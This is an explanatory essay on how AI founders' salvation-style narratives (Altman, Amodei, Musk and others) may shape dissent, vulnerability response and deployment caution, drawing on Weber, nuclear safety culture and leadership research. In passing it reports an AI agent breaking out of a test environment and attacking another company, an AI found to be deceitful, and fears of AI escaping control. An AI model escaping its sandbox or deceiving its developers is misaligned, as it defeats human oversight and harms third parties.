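# How charismatic founder narratives shape safety culture and risk tolerance at AI companies

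## What are a charismatic founder narrative and a safety culture?

A charismatic founder narrative is a story that ties a company's purpose and success to its founder's vision and personality. The idea grew out of the sociology of religion and politics. A safety culture is the set of shared habits that shape how people in an organization notice, report and act on danger, a concept that came from the study of nuclear accidents. Both ideas apply to artificial intelligence (AI) companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose founders have said AI could save or ruin humanity.

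Critics of these companies worry that a charismatic founder narrative weakens safety culture, because people who believe a founder will save the world from disease or catastrophe may argue less, take reported faults less seriously and release products sooner. This is plausible, but so is the possibility that people who believe they are handling something catastrophic take more care than people selling office software. Deciding between the two requires fairly exact definitions of terms that most people use loosely.

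### Charisma

The idea of charisma as a kind of authority comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) sorts authority by why people accept it. Under legal authority, people obey an office, within limits set by written rules. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief whose position custom has made sacred. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they trust that person's revelation, heroism or exemplary character. The classification depends only on how followers see the leader, so Weber put Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, in the same class as war heroes and shamans, even though he allowed that Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler.

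The difference between bureaucratic and charismatic authority matters most to people who disagree with those in charge. In Weber's bureaucracy, a subordinate can state a grievance and appeal to a higher office. Pure charismatic authority has no hierarchy, formal rules or fixed areas of responsibility, and the leader intervenes at will. Followers have a duty to recognize the leader, and resisting violates that duty, so an objection can easily be taken for disloyalty, regardless of the information it contains. A charismatic leader also tends to lose authority after going too long without success, or if that success doesn't benefit the followers, which gives the leader a motive to produce visible successes and hide failures.

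This pure kind of charisma does not last, because followers want families and secure positions, and someone eventually has to succeed the leader. Weber called the change that follows routinization, in which personal authority turns into tradition, rules, or a mixture of the two. Groups have chosen successors by looking for a child with the right signs (the Dalai Lama), consulting oracles, letting the leader name an heir, or following a bloodline. The charisma can survive this change. Parsons (1947), in *The Institutionalization of Authority*, described it as passing from the leader to an institution, whose later office-holders exercise it indirectly. The sociologist of religion Swatos gives the example of ordained clergy, whose office makes their acts sacred largely regardless of their character.

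No AI company is a pure case of charismatic authority. Each has contracts, salaries and a board, and several have a safety framework, meaning published rules on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. These are all forms of legal authority in Weber's sense, so the practical question is how often a founder's personal standing overrides them. Routinization also makes it hard to tell whether employees are devoted to the founder or to a mission the founder once announced, which is now written into charters and hiring pages. If staff behave the same way after the founder leaves, their behavior did not depend on the founder's presence.

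Weber never explained what the gift consisted of, and many later researchers defined charismatic leaders as those who have extraordinary effects on their followers. This definition is circular, because no study can test whether charisma produces devotion if charisma means having devoted followers. *Charisma* (Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues, 2016) proposes defining it by what the leader does: "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". The leader justifies the mission by appeal to right and wrong, describes it in vivid images and metaphors, and shows conviction by displaying emotion. A founder who tells staff that they owe a cure to the sick, compares the work to the moon landing and chokes up while doing so has used all three. Researchers can then measure separately whether anyone follows. In ordinary speech, "charisma" usually means the influence a leader gains through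 these signals, as distinct from rank, reward or expertise.

Antonakis and colleagues do not assume that a leader's signals, such as a moving speech, accurately reflect the leader's competence or the merit of the cause. Followers still infer competence, courage and wisdom from them, and give the leader the benefit of the doubt when they cannot judge performance directly. *When do charismatic leaders rise to the top job*, an LSE blog post on this research, reports that charisma mattered most when signs of performance were unclear. At a company building a technology that nobody has built before, those signs are unclear for years at a time.

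Much leadership research measures charisma by asking followers to rate their boss in questionnaires. People who know their company is thriving may rate the boss as more inspiring for that reason alone, so a correlation between these ratings and company results, good or bad, does not show which came first.

Organizational psychologists also separate personalized from socialized charisma. A leader with personalized charisma uses followers' devotion for private ends and expects obedience, while one with socialized charisma directs it toward the good of the group and helps followers think and act for themselves. Socialized leaders are usually considered more likely to do good, and accountability structures are a common safeguard against personalized ones. Antonakis and colleagues deliberately leave the leader's morality out of their definition of charisma. This is reasonable because both kinds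 of leader talk about serving humanity, and outsiders cannot infer motives from a speech. They can more easily observe whether anyone can overrule the leader and what happens to those who try.

### Salvation-style framing

Salvation has been part of the theory of charisma from the beginning. Antonakis and colleagues trace the idea from Weber, whose charismatic leaders deliver their followers from great upheaval, to the political scientist Robert Tucker, who in 1968 described such leaders as messianic figures arising from distress. They add that charisma does not need a crisis. Charisma and the promise of salvation can therefore occur separately, as when a charismatic chief executive sells furniture or an official without charisma announces that a vaccine will save millions.

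Salvation-style framing, applied to a technology, has four parts:

- a great danger or want, such as disease, poverty or extinction;
- a promise that the technology will deliver humanity from it;
- a particular group that must bring the deliverance about;
- urgency, because delay costs lives or lets someone worse get there first.

The framing could push a company toward either caution or haste. Suppose that one more month of testing would lower the probability of a disaster by *d*, that the disaster would do harm *L*, and that a month of the technology's benefits is worth *B*. Waiting is worthwhile when *d* × *L* is greater than *B*. If *d* is one in a thousand, the disaster has to be more than a thousand times as bad as the loss of a month's benefits. A founder who convinces the staff that cures for most diseases are close raises their estimate of *B*, which makes the month of testing harder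 to justify. Convincing them that the technology could kill everyone raises their estimate of *L* and has the opposite effect. The third and fourth parts can undo that second effect, because staff who believe that a careless rival will otherwise arrive first will think that waiting adds to the danger, and even sincere fear will give them a reason to hurry.

### Safety culture

In April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount that the plant had delayed the test for many hours so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift did not recognize the hazard this delay created. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture"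 in its report on the accident that same year. The term spread before people agreed on what it meant, and the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority.

The IAEA group divided responsibility for safety culture between managers and staff. Managers build the framework by saying plainly that safety can override production, not rewarding output alone, and not punishing errors in ways that teach people to hide them. Staff bring a questioning attitude, a careful approach and a readiness to report. The group held that safety culture "flows down from actions by the senior management". If that is right, a founder's conduct should affect the habits of employees who have never met the founder.

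James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, broke the idea into parts that an investigator can look for. Chernobyl had drawn Reason to the human side of major accidents, according to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a safety consultancy's retrospective. Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) describes four components:

- In a reporting culture, people disclose their own errors and near misses.
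- In a just culture, they trust that honest mistakes will go unpunished, and they know which conduct will not.
- In a flexible culture, decisions pass in an emergency to whoever knows most, whatever that person's rank.
- In a learning culture, the organization draws the right conclusions from what people report and makes large changes when it has to.

Safety culture is easily confused with voice, psychological safety and safety climate. Suppose an engineer discovers, a week before a launch, that a safeguard does not work. Telling a manager is an example of *voice*, which means raising a concern, objection or suggestion at work. *Psychological safety* is the team's shared belief that nobody will be punished for speaking up. *Safety climate* is how much the engineer and colleagues would say, in a survey, that the company values safety. Safety culture includes all of this as well as what happens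 afterwards, such as whether the manager passes the news on, whether the company delays the launch, and whether anyone checks the other safeguards.

Employees may be able to raise safety concerns without affecting decisions. *Safety culture*, guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, observes that people who know of a hazard may ignore it because that is the custom, because a complaint would be unwelcome, or because nothing would come of it. Psychological safety helps when people fear a complaint would be unwelcome, but does little when they expect nothing to come of it. Kroll and colleagues recount that before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from prevailing.

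Kroll and colleagues, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, also warn against treating culture like an operating system that an organization can install. A culture may make it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the organization decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss. Similarly, an official critic without information, protection or influence may supply only the appearance of scrutiny, and experiments with assigned devil's advocates find little benefit when the dissent is not authentic. A safety team on an organization chart and a founder's speech about safety are therefore both weak evidence of a safety culture. The IAEA's advisers expected every organization they addressed to reply that it already did all this. The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*,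 advises looking for places where conduct conflicts with professed values, then finding out what drives the conduct.

### Three claims to test

The worry about charismatic founders combines three claims, each with its own mechanism. If recognizing the leader is a duty, staff will dissent less. If a charismatic leader enjoys the benefit of the doubt, people will disbelieve reports of a weakness, which will slow the vulnerability response (everything an organization does between the first sign of a weakness and its repair and disclosure). And if followers copy the leader, a bold founder will produce a bold company. Fanelli and Misangyi (2006), summarizing earlier theory, include risk taking and optimism among the leader behaviours that subordinates come to see as desirable and legitimate. A bold company would show less deployment caution, meaning less willingness to delay, limit or withdraw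 a product because of its risks.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dissent | Staff who know of a danger keep quiet out of devotion or fear; leaders treat critics as traitors to the mission | Believers in the mission object openly, keep their jobs and sometimes change the decision |
| Slower vulnerability response | Managers dismiss reports that contradict the founder's story; known faults stay open longer than at similar companies | The company repairs and discloses faults as fast as its peers, including embarrassing ones |
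| Less deployment caution | The founder cuts testing short or overrules a safety objection in the name of the mission | The company gives up revenue or a lead over rivals in order to delay, limit or withdraw a product |

Most signs of a company's safety culture are ambiguous. A public letter from employees shows that some of them will speak, but it may also show that speaking inside the company had failed. Employees may stay silent because they are afraid or because there is no problem, so silence is informative only when someone demonstrably knew of a danger. A company that discloses many weaknesses may be searching harder than its rivals, so the time from first report to repair is a better measure than the number disclosed. Companies delay launches because they lack chips as well as out of caution. An early, limited release can also be cautious, on the theory that small exposures reveal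 faults while they are still easy to correct.

Any one of the three claims can also be false while the others are true. Staff might argue loudly at a company that releases everything early anyway. Companies can also develop bad habits without a charismatic founder. When an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bond portfolio, the bank's risk department changed the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. Kroll and colleagues blame a focus on short-term profit and a culture that rejected unwelcome news, and their account includes no saviour figure. Blaming a founder's narrative therefore requires more evidence than the presence of a charismatic founder and a safety failure at the same company. It requires a comparison with companies that lack such a founder, a change when the founder arrives or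 leaves, or records of people giving the mission as their reason for ignoring a warning. Even then, competition between companies, investors' money and the founder's legal control over shares and board seats could each produce the same silence, slowness and haste.

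## What do the founders of AI companies promise?

In essays, interviews and speeches, the founders of AI companies have promised that AI will cure most diseases and end scarcity. Several have also warned that it could wipe out humanity. Nearly all of these founders use one of the four parts of salvation-style framing, the promise of deliverance, and most use another, a danger or need to be delivered from. They disagree much more about whether their own company has to bring about that deliverance.

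### Sam Altman

Sam Altman, a cofounder and the chief executive of OpenAI, writes mostly about abundance. In his September 2024 post "The Intelligence Age", quoted in Fortune (2024), he predicted a future "so bright that no one can do it justice". He thought superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, might be "a few thousand days" away. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's people loved their current products but were "here for the glorious future", according to the news report *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’*. A month later, Altman (2025) could imagine "a world where we cure all diseases".

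In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote, "The takeoff has started." Futurists use "singularity" to mean the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman describes present suffering ("People still die of disease") and promises that with abundant intelligence and energy, plus good governance, people "can theoretically have anything else". But he credits the work to "the whole industry, not just OpenAI", and he wants no person, company or country to hold too much of the result. He also says developers should solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term) before making superintelligence cheap and widespread. He doesn't discuss what OpenAI should do if alignment takes longer than the rest of the work.

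The urgency is clearest in "Abundant Intelligence", a post Altman published in September 2025, one day after OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for ten gigawatts of data centers. He argued for building more of them by suggesting that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI cure cancer, or else tutor every student on earth. With too little computing power, he wrote, society would have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build".

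By 2026, Altman was denying that OpenAI had to be the savior. "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone," he wrote in OpenAI's *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). That same month, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he compared the pull of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, to Tolkien's ring of power. His proposed solution, as quoted by The Decoder, was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". His private view had once been closer to the savior story. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public through litigation, Altman argued that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first.

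In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry" that led the company to iterative deployment, its term for releasing systems in steps and fixing the faults that appear in use. An employee could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's best-known act of restraint was a mistake. Yet in the same document Altman promises "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty", and expects periods when OpenAI and others must solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

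### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei left OpenAI and cofounded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. His promises are more specific than Altman's. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and often years later than they could have, which suggests to him that talent is the bottleneck. Millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel laureate and able to direct laboratory work, would supply that talent.

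He doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year, because animal experiments take months, human trials take years, and intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also concedes that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong". Still, a tenfold speed-up means that powerful AI would do about ten months of ordinary medical research in one month, which makes a month of extra testing look like a long delay.

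In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to picture a country of 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027, and lists what a national security adviser should fear from it, including AI systems that escape control, terrorists with biological weapons, and dictators. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. He still doesn't recommend stopping. He argues that if one company holds back, others will build the technology nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies hold back, authoritarian states will carry on. He would deny those states advanced chips and have democracies use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

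Amodei argues that democracies must build AI, without singling out Anthropic. But a careful company in a democracy can easily infer that its own role is important. The argument also depends on the empirical claim that rivals would build the same technology nearly as soon. If they would take two years longer, a pause by one company would delay the technology by two years.

In the 2024 essay, Amodei objected to AI leaders who talk as though they had to bring about the new world single-handedly, like prophets, and he thought it dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms. In 2026 he condemned a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk, and a footnote added that "prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom" are unhelpful for basically the same reasons. He doesn't always avoid such language himself. The 2026 essay calls the arrival of AI a "rite of passage" and a test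 of "our spirit and our soul", and it ends with "We have no time to lose."

### Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Elon Musk comes closest of the founders to the complete pattern. In 2014 he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that building AI was like summoning a demon. He cofounded OpenAI the next year as a counterweight to Google. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and a few months later he launched his own company, xAI, which he presented as the truth-seeking alternative to rivals he considered dangerous. He has also predicted that AI will make jobs unnecessary. In July 2026 he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In one of those advances, an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment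 and attacked another company.

Demis Hassabis, who cofounded DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI that predicts protein structures. He told the CBS program *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. But he has also proposed an international research body for AGI, modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN, so that no single company would take the final steps. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in a July 2025 letter titled "Personal Superintelligence", promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals. He wrote little about catastrophe and warned mainly of rival companies that would direct superintelligence centrally and leave people living on handouts. He described the rest of the decade as the decisive period.

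| Founder | Danger or want | Deliverance by AI | A particular group must build it | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Present (disease, scarcity) | Present | Mostly absent in public; present in the 2015 email | Present (build computing power now) |
| Amodei | Present (disease; AI itself) | Present, with numbers and limits | Partly present (democracies, careful developers) | Present |
| Musk | Present (AI itself) | Present | Present (his own companies) | Present |
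| Hassabis | Present (disease) | Present | Mostly absent | Weak |
| Zuckerberg | Weak | Present | Partly present (Meta against centralizing rivals) | Present |

### Is this a religion?

Scholars compared technology to religion long before these companies existed. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western engineers inherited a medieval Christian hope that the useful arts could restore the perfection Adam lost. His evidence comes from writings by people ranging from ninth-century monks to Francis Bacon to the builders of rockets, nuclear weapons and early AI. Noble thought this hope did practical harm because people who seek transcendence lose interest in ordinary human needs.

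In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found the same elements in both, including a corrupt present, an imminent break in history, and a new world in which the saved receive better bodies. He also did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, and argued that these books help the field win public esteem and research money.

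In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the argument to today's AI companies. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that all of these movements promise a technological utopia and inherit ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. They cite the movements' founding texts and the people and donors the movements share with AI companies. They also object on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because it has no specified task to test against.

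The bundle is rather loose. Some rationalists and effective altruists are among the loudest in calling for a halt to AI development, while others are building AI, so membership predicts little about how much caution someone wants. The engineering objection is the stronger part of the paper and doesn't depend on the bundle.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker interviews scientists and believers, and argues from physics and biology that the promised Mars colonies, digital immortality and endless exponential growth mostly cannot happen. He describes the outlook behind these promises as a belief in salvation through technology. The blog Continuations reads Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* in a similar way, finding a deep longing beneath its "veneer of rational argument". This reading is hard to test because the blogger treats Amodei's numbers and footnotes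 as part of the veneer.

For *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees and executives. She compares AI companies to colonial empires, which also used a civilizing mission to justify taking resources. She cites a 2013 blog post in which Altman wrote that the most successful founders are trying to create "something closer to a religion" and find that a company is the easiest way to do it.

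Hao's reporting is the main source for the rituals around Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who was its chief scientist until 2024. Sutskever led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI" at a holiday party in 2022. At a retreat for senior staff, he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that OpenAI had believed safe and then found to be deceitful. In 2023 he told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. One researcher told Hao that Sutskever was among those who expected AGI to bring about a rapture.

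These accounts rest on participants' memories, and a chant at a party may be partly a joke. The effigy also fits poorly with the claim that quasi-religious belief makes people reckless, because the lesson of the ceremony was that OpenAI's leaders had a duty to destroy a dangerous system, however much work had gone into it.

### Belief and salesmanship

Many critics see the promises as marketing. TechSpot pointed out that Altman forecast superintelligence in "a few thousand days" while OpenAI was seeking $6 billion to $6.5 billion from investors. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* says he has raised billions "largely on the strength of his rhetoric". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of his statements sound like "hustles" or "pitches" even if he believes them.

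The founders' beliefs predate their fundraising, though. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei coauthored a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about extinction and often criticizes the labs, found Amodei's 2026 essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements and work (Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*). Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* also accepts that Altman's warnings are long-standing, criticizing him for calling for calm after he "spent a decade sounding the alarm".

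Money probably explains the timing and tone of these texts better than it explains the beliefs in them. A sincere founder can still choose to publish in the week of a funding round. Sincerity may matter less to safety culture than it seems to, because charisma in Weber's sense depends on what followers believe. A sincere founder could even be more dangerous than a cynical one, who knows that the promise to cure cancer is a sales line and can discount it when deciding whether to delay a launch.

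Some of the forecasts have also begun to come true. Altman predicted in June 2025 that 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights". In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Amodei's list of what powerful AI would do included proving unsolved theorems. But by his own account, medicine faces limits that mathematics does not, because it needs cell cultures and patients. Mathematical results like this one make the predictions about AI's intelligence more credible, but they don't show that the promised cures will arrive on schedule.

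Calling a forecast religious doesn't refute it. Warnings about nuclear war also describe a sudden end of the world that a few people could prevent, and nuclear weapons are real. The comparison is more useful for asking how people hold a belief and whether they change it when the evidence changes. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 that it could be one to two years away, so his earliest date had slipped by about a year. He hedged both times, but his forecasts would look more like prophecy if the date slipped a few more times and he remained just as confident.

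### The approach to the stock market

The companies' formal documents became more sober as they approached the public markets, which suggests that the grand talk was not only a way to impress investors. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026) counts twelve mentions of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter and two in its 2026 principles. TechRadar also noticed that AGI had become less prominent, and remarked that the company had credited the principles to Altman as though they were a personal mission statement. Altman now also uses the mission to explain OpenAI's finances. He writes that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and attributes it to a belief in universal prosperity.

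Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share the concern. The section's length is weak evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings, since shareholders can sue American companies that fail to disclose a risk.

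Two commentators thought Anthropic's warnings had shrunk in its IPO filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down its willingness to pay for safety, and wants to claim a big mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing says little about risks to anyone else. Anthropic's urgency had also become commercial. On Mowshowitz's reading, its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

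Altman continued to make bold claims outside formal documents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that he expected the result to be "hugely positive". Word counts can also mislead, since Amodei already disliked the term AGI in 2024 but still had high expectations for the technology. Lawyers, political hostility and a larger audience could each have made the official texts more sober without changing what the founders believe.

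### From texts to conduct

Founders' texts show which arguments employees can use. A manager at OpenAI who wants to launch on time can cite Altman on the cures that depend on more computing power, and an engineer who wants another month of testing can cite him on erring toward caution. At Anthropic, the same two people could quote Amodei on curing diseases and on the 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. The essays cannot show which of them would win, or whether the engineer would feel able to raise the matter.

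Founders also write for investors, regulators and recruits, and other people help them revise. Amodei thanks "very many of the staff at Anthropic" for comments on drafts of his 2026 essay, so employees could comment, but the acknowledgment doesn't show whether anyone told him he was wrong. Altman writes that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". Internal messages, sworn testimony and the later careers of employees who scrutinized the company are better evidence of whether he meant it.

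## Do charismatic leaders make people less willing to disagree?

Leadership research offers only modest evidence that charismatic leaders make people less willing to disagree. In experiments, people hide their emotions when they think about a charismatic leader, and they remember slightly less of a charismatic speech. But employees who call their boss inspiring usually report speaking up more. The surveys behind that finding are seriously flawed because their questionnaires mix up what leaders do with how much employees like them.

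The theory that charisma silences people has five steps:

1. Employees admire the leader and stop checking what the leader says.
2. They identify with the mission, so its success feels like their own.
3. They censor themselves, because voicing a doubt might hurt the cause.
4. The leader and other believers treat any remaining doubt as disloyalty.
5. The doubters quit or lose their jobs, and the people who stay agree with each other more than before.

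Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, on groups including students, factory workers and churchgoers, but have not followed one workforce through the whole sequence.

### Admiration and scrutiny

In July 2008, the leadership researcher Jochen Menges heard Barack Obama speak to 200,000 people in Berlin. According to TED's *The dark side of charisma* (2017), Menges felt mesmerized and expected the people around him to look joyful, but they looked "frozen". Menges, Kilduff and colleagues followed up on this impression with three studies, reported in *The awestruck effect* (2015). According to the University of Cambridge, the studies involved several hundred people from universities and companies in Germany and Switzerland.

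In one study, students wrote about either a charismatic leader or a leader in general. They then watched a film clip in which a couple either reunited or lost a friend, while researchers recorded their faces. Students who had written about a charismatic leader showed less emotion during both clips. In another study, students imagined working for a boss who was high or low in either charisma or individual consideration, meaning warmth and attention to each employee. They then imagined learning, after months of work on an important project, that senior management either loved it or had dropped it. Those with a charismatic boss reported suppressing their emotions more, whether the news was good or bad. Considerate bosses tended to have the opposite effect.

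Based on other research on emotion suppression, Menges and colleagues suspect that hiding emotion uses up mental effort that people need for judging what a leader says. Their own studies measured facial expressions and questionnaire answers, not whether people noticed a bad argument. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary is that charisma "may carry costs for followers" if suppression impairs thinking. Even an engineer who hides emotion in front of the founder can still report a fault later.

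For *The effect of charismatic leaders on followers' memory, error detection, persuasion*, Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues (2022) filmed an actor and an actress giving charismatic and neutral versions of speeches on climate change. The charismatic script used 58 charismatic tactics, such as stories and rhetorical questions, in 92 sentences, while the neutral script used 12 in 88. The actors used at least five times as many gestures and facial expressions in the charismatic version. Both scripts contained four false statements, including the claim that fossil fuels include "oil, coal and wind".

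One hundred participants each watched one video, then picked out which statements the speaker had made and judged whether each was true. They caught about a third of the errors in both versions. The results were only about 1.5 times as likely if charisma had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence either way. With four errors per speech and 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

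Participants did remember the charismatic version slightly less well. They correctly judged whether a statement had appeared in the speech 62% of the time, compared with 66% for the neutral version and 50% expected from guessing. The difference was not statistically significant in some checks that excluded a few participants. In a second experiment with 140 people, the charismatic speakers were no more persuasive and did not attract larger donations to an environmental group. The speeches may not have been stirring enough, since viewers in a pilot test gave the charismatic versions of the first speech an average charisma rating of 4.1, compared with 3.6 for the neutral ones.

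A brain-imaging study by Uffe Schjoedt and co-authors (2011) tested people with stronger reasons for awe. Eighteen Christians who believed in healing prayer and 18 nonbelievers listened to recorded prayers in a scanner. The researchers told them that the speakers included non-Christians, ordinary Christians and Christians with healing powers, but all the speakers were ordinary Christians. When the believers thought they were hearing a healer, activity fell in parts of the prefrontal cortex that help people plan, monitor and evaluate. Believers with larger drops later rated the speakers as more charismatic.

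The design was clever because only the listeners' belief about the speaker changed. But lower activity in these areas could reflect absorption or relaxation rather than suspended judgment, and the researchers gave the listeners no errors to catch. Engelbert and colleagues cite the result to support their own hypothesis but advise caution about its methods and setting. Husain, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, reviewed 105 brain studies and found them too varied to pool statistically. This small study of prayer is therefore weak evidence of how employees react in a product meeting.

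### Identification with the mission

Admiration might matter more through its effect on people's sense of who they are. McGuire, McAllister and colleagues, in *The Power and Peril of Awe in Leadership*, propose that awe makes people less focused on themselves and more attached to something larger. Attachment to the leader produces hero worship, attachment to the group produces favoritism toward insiders, and attachment to humanity produces a general willingness to help. A leader who believes that one side's gain is another's loss strengthens loyalty to the leader or group and weakens concern for everyone else.

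McGuire and colleagues offer a theory but no new data. If they are right, a founder's talk of benefiting humanity could make employees more conscientious, while talk of beating a dangerous rival could make them partisans. Many salvation-style stories include both kinds of talk.

In a survey of 888 bank employees under 76 branch managers, Ronit Kark, Boas Shamir and Gilad Chen (2003) found some evidence that attachment to a leader is distinct from attachment to a group. Employees who identified with their manager personally tended to depend more on the manager, while those who identified with their work group tended to feel more capable. The survey cannot show whether the identification came before the dependence or confidence, but it suggests that devotion to a founder and devotion to a company could have quite different effects on dissent.

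Employees who are more devoted to their company seem, on average, to disagree more. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis that pooled results from 40 studies, found that employees who identified more strongly with their organization also spoke up more. This makes sense, because people who care about a company have more reason to fix its problems. But it fits poorly with the five-step theory, which depends on people who believe in a mission going quiet. They might still go quiet about problems that threaten the mission itself, such as a reason to delay a launch, but an average across all kinds of speaking up can't show whether they do.

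### Silence, quarrels and asking for input

*How Leader Narcissism Links to Team Voice Behavior* (Zhou, Yin and Sun, 2021) directly studies speaking up, but in teams with narcissistic rather than charismatic leaders. Narcissism here means a personality trait, not a disorder, marked by an inflated but fragile sense of self, little empathy, and a need for admiration. Only some charismatic leaders have this trait.

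The study covered 223 frontline employees in 60 teams at a manufacturing company in Zhuzhou, China. Teams with more narcissistic leaders spoke up less. The correlation was −0.45, so differences in leader narcissism could statistically account for about a fifth of the differences in how much teams spoke up. The researchers think that narcissistic leaders ask for input less often and that their teams conclude it is unwelcome. After they accounted for how often leaders asked and how welcome employees thought criticism was, the remaining link between narcissism and speaking up was not statistically significant.

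The team leaders rated their own narcissism and, a month later, how much their employees spoke up. Leaders with a low opinion of other people might have underrated how much their employees said. The link between narcissism and asking for input avoids this problem, because employees reported how often their leaders asked, and it was just as strong (−0.49). The study covered one company in one country, and the researchers say their data cannot establish cause. Other studies have produced contradictory findings about narcissism and the extra things employees choose to do at work, which *The controversial relationship between narcissistic leadership and voluntary work behaviours*, a meta-analysis of 52 articles, took as its starting point.

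Leaders may avoid input out of insecurity as well as arrogance. Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel (2014) found that managers who doubted their competence asked for less input, apparently because employees' ideas threatened their egos. Employees could therefore be as quiet under an insecure manager as under an overconfident one.

Charismatic leaders can also make a team argue more. Igor Kotlyar and Len Karakowsky of York University in Canada studied groups of business students solving strategic problems for companies. Teams whose leaders showed charismatic qualities tended to have the most dysfunctional conflict and often made weaker decisions, reports YFile, the university's news site. Kotlyar and Karakowsky think that charismatic leaders tie the task to each member's self-esteem, so members attack other people's ideas more aggressively, take criticism badly and cling to their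 own positions. They applied this finding to executive teams, but the students had no careers at stake and their leaders could not fire anyone. The result still suggests that teams that argue a lot aren't necessarily careful, because they can shout down a warning.

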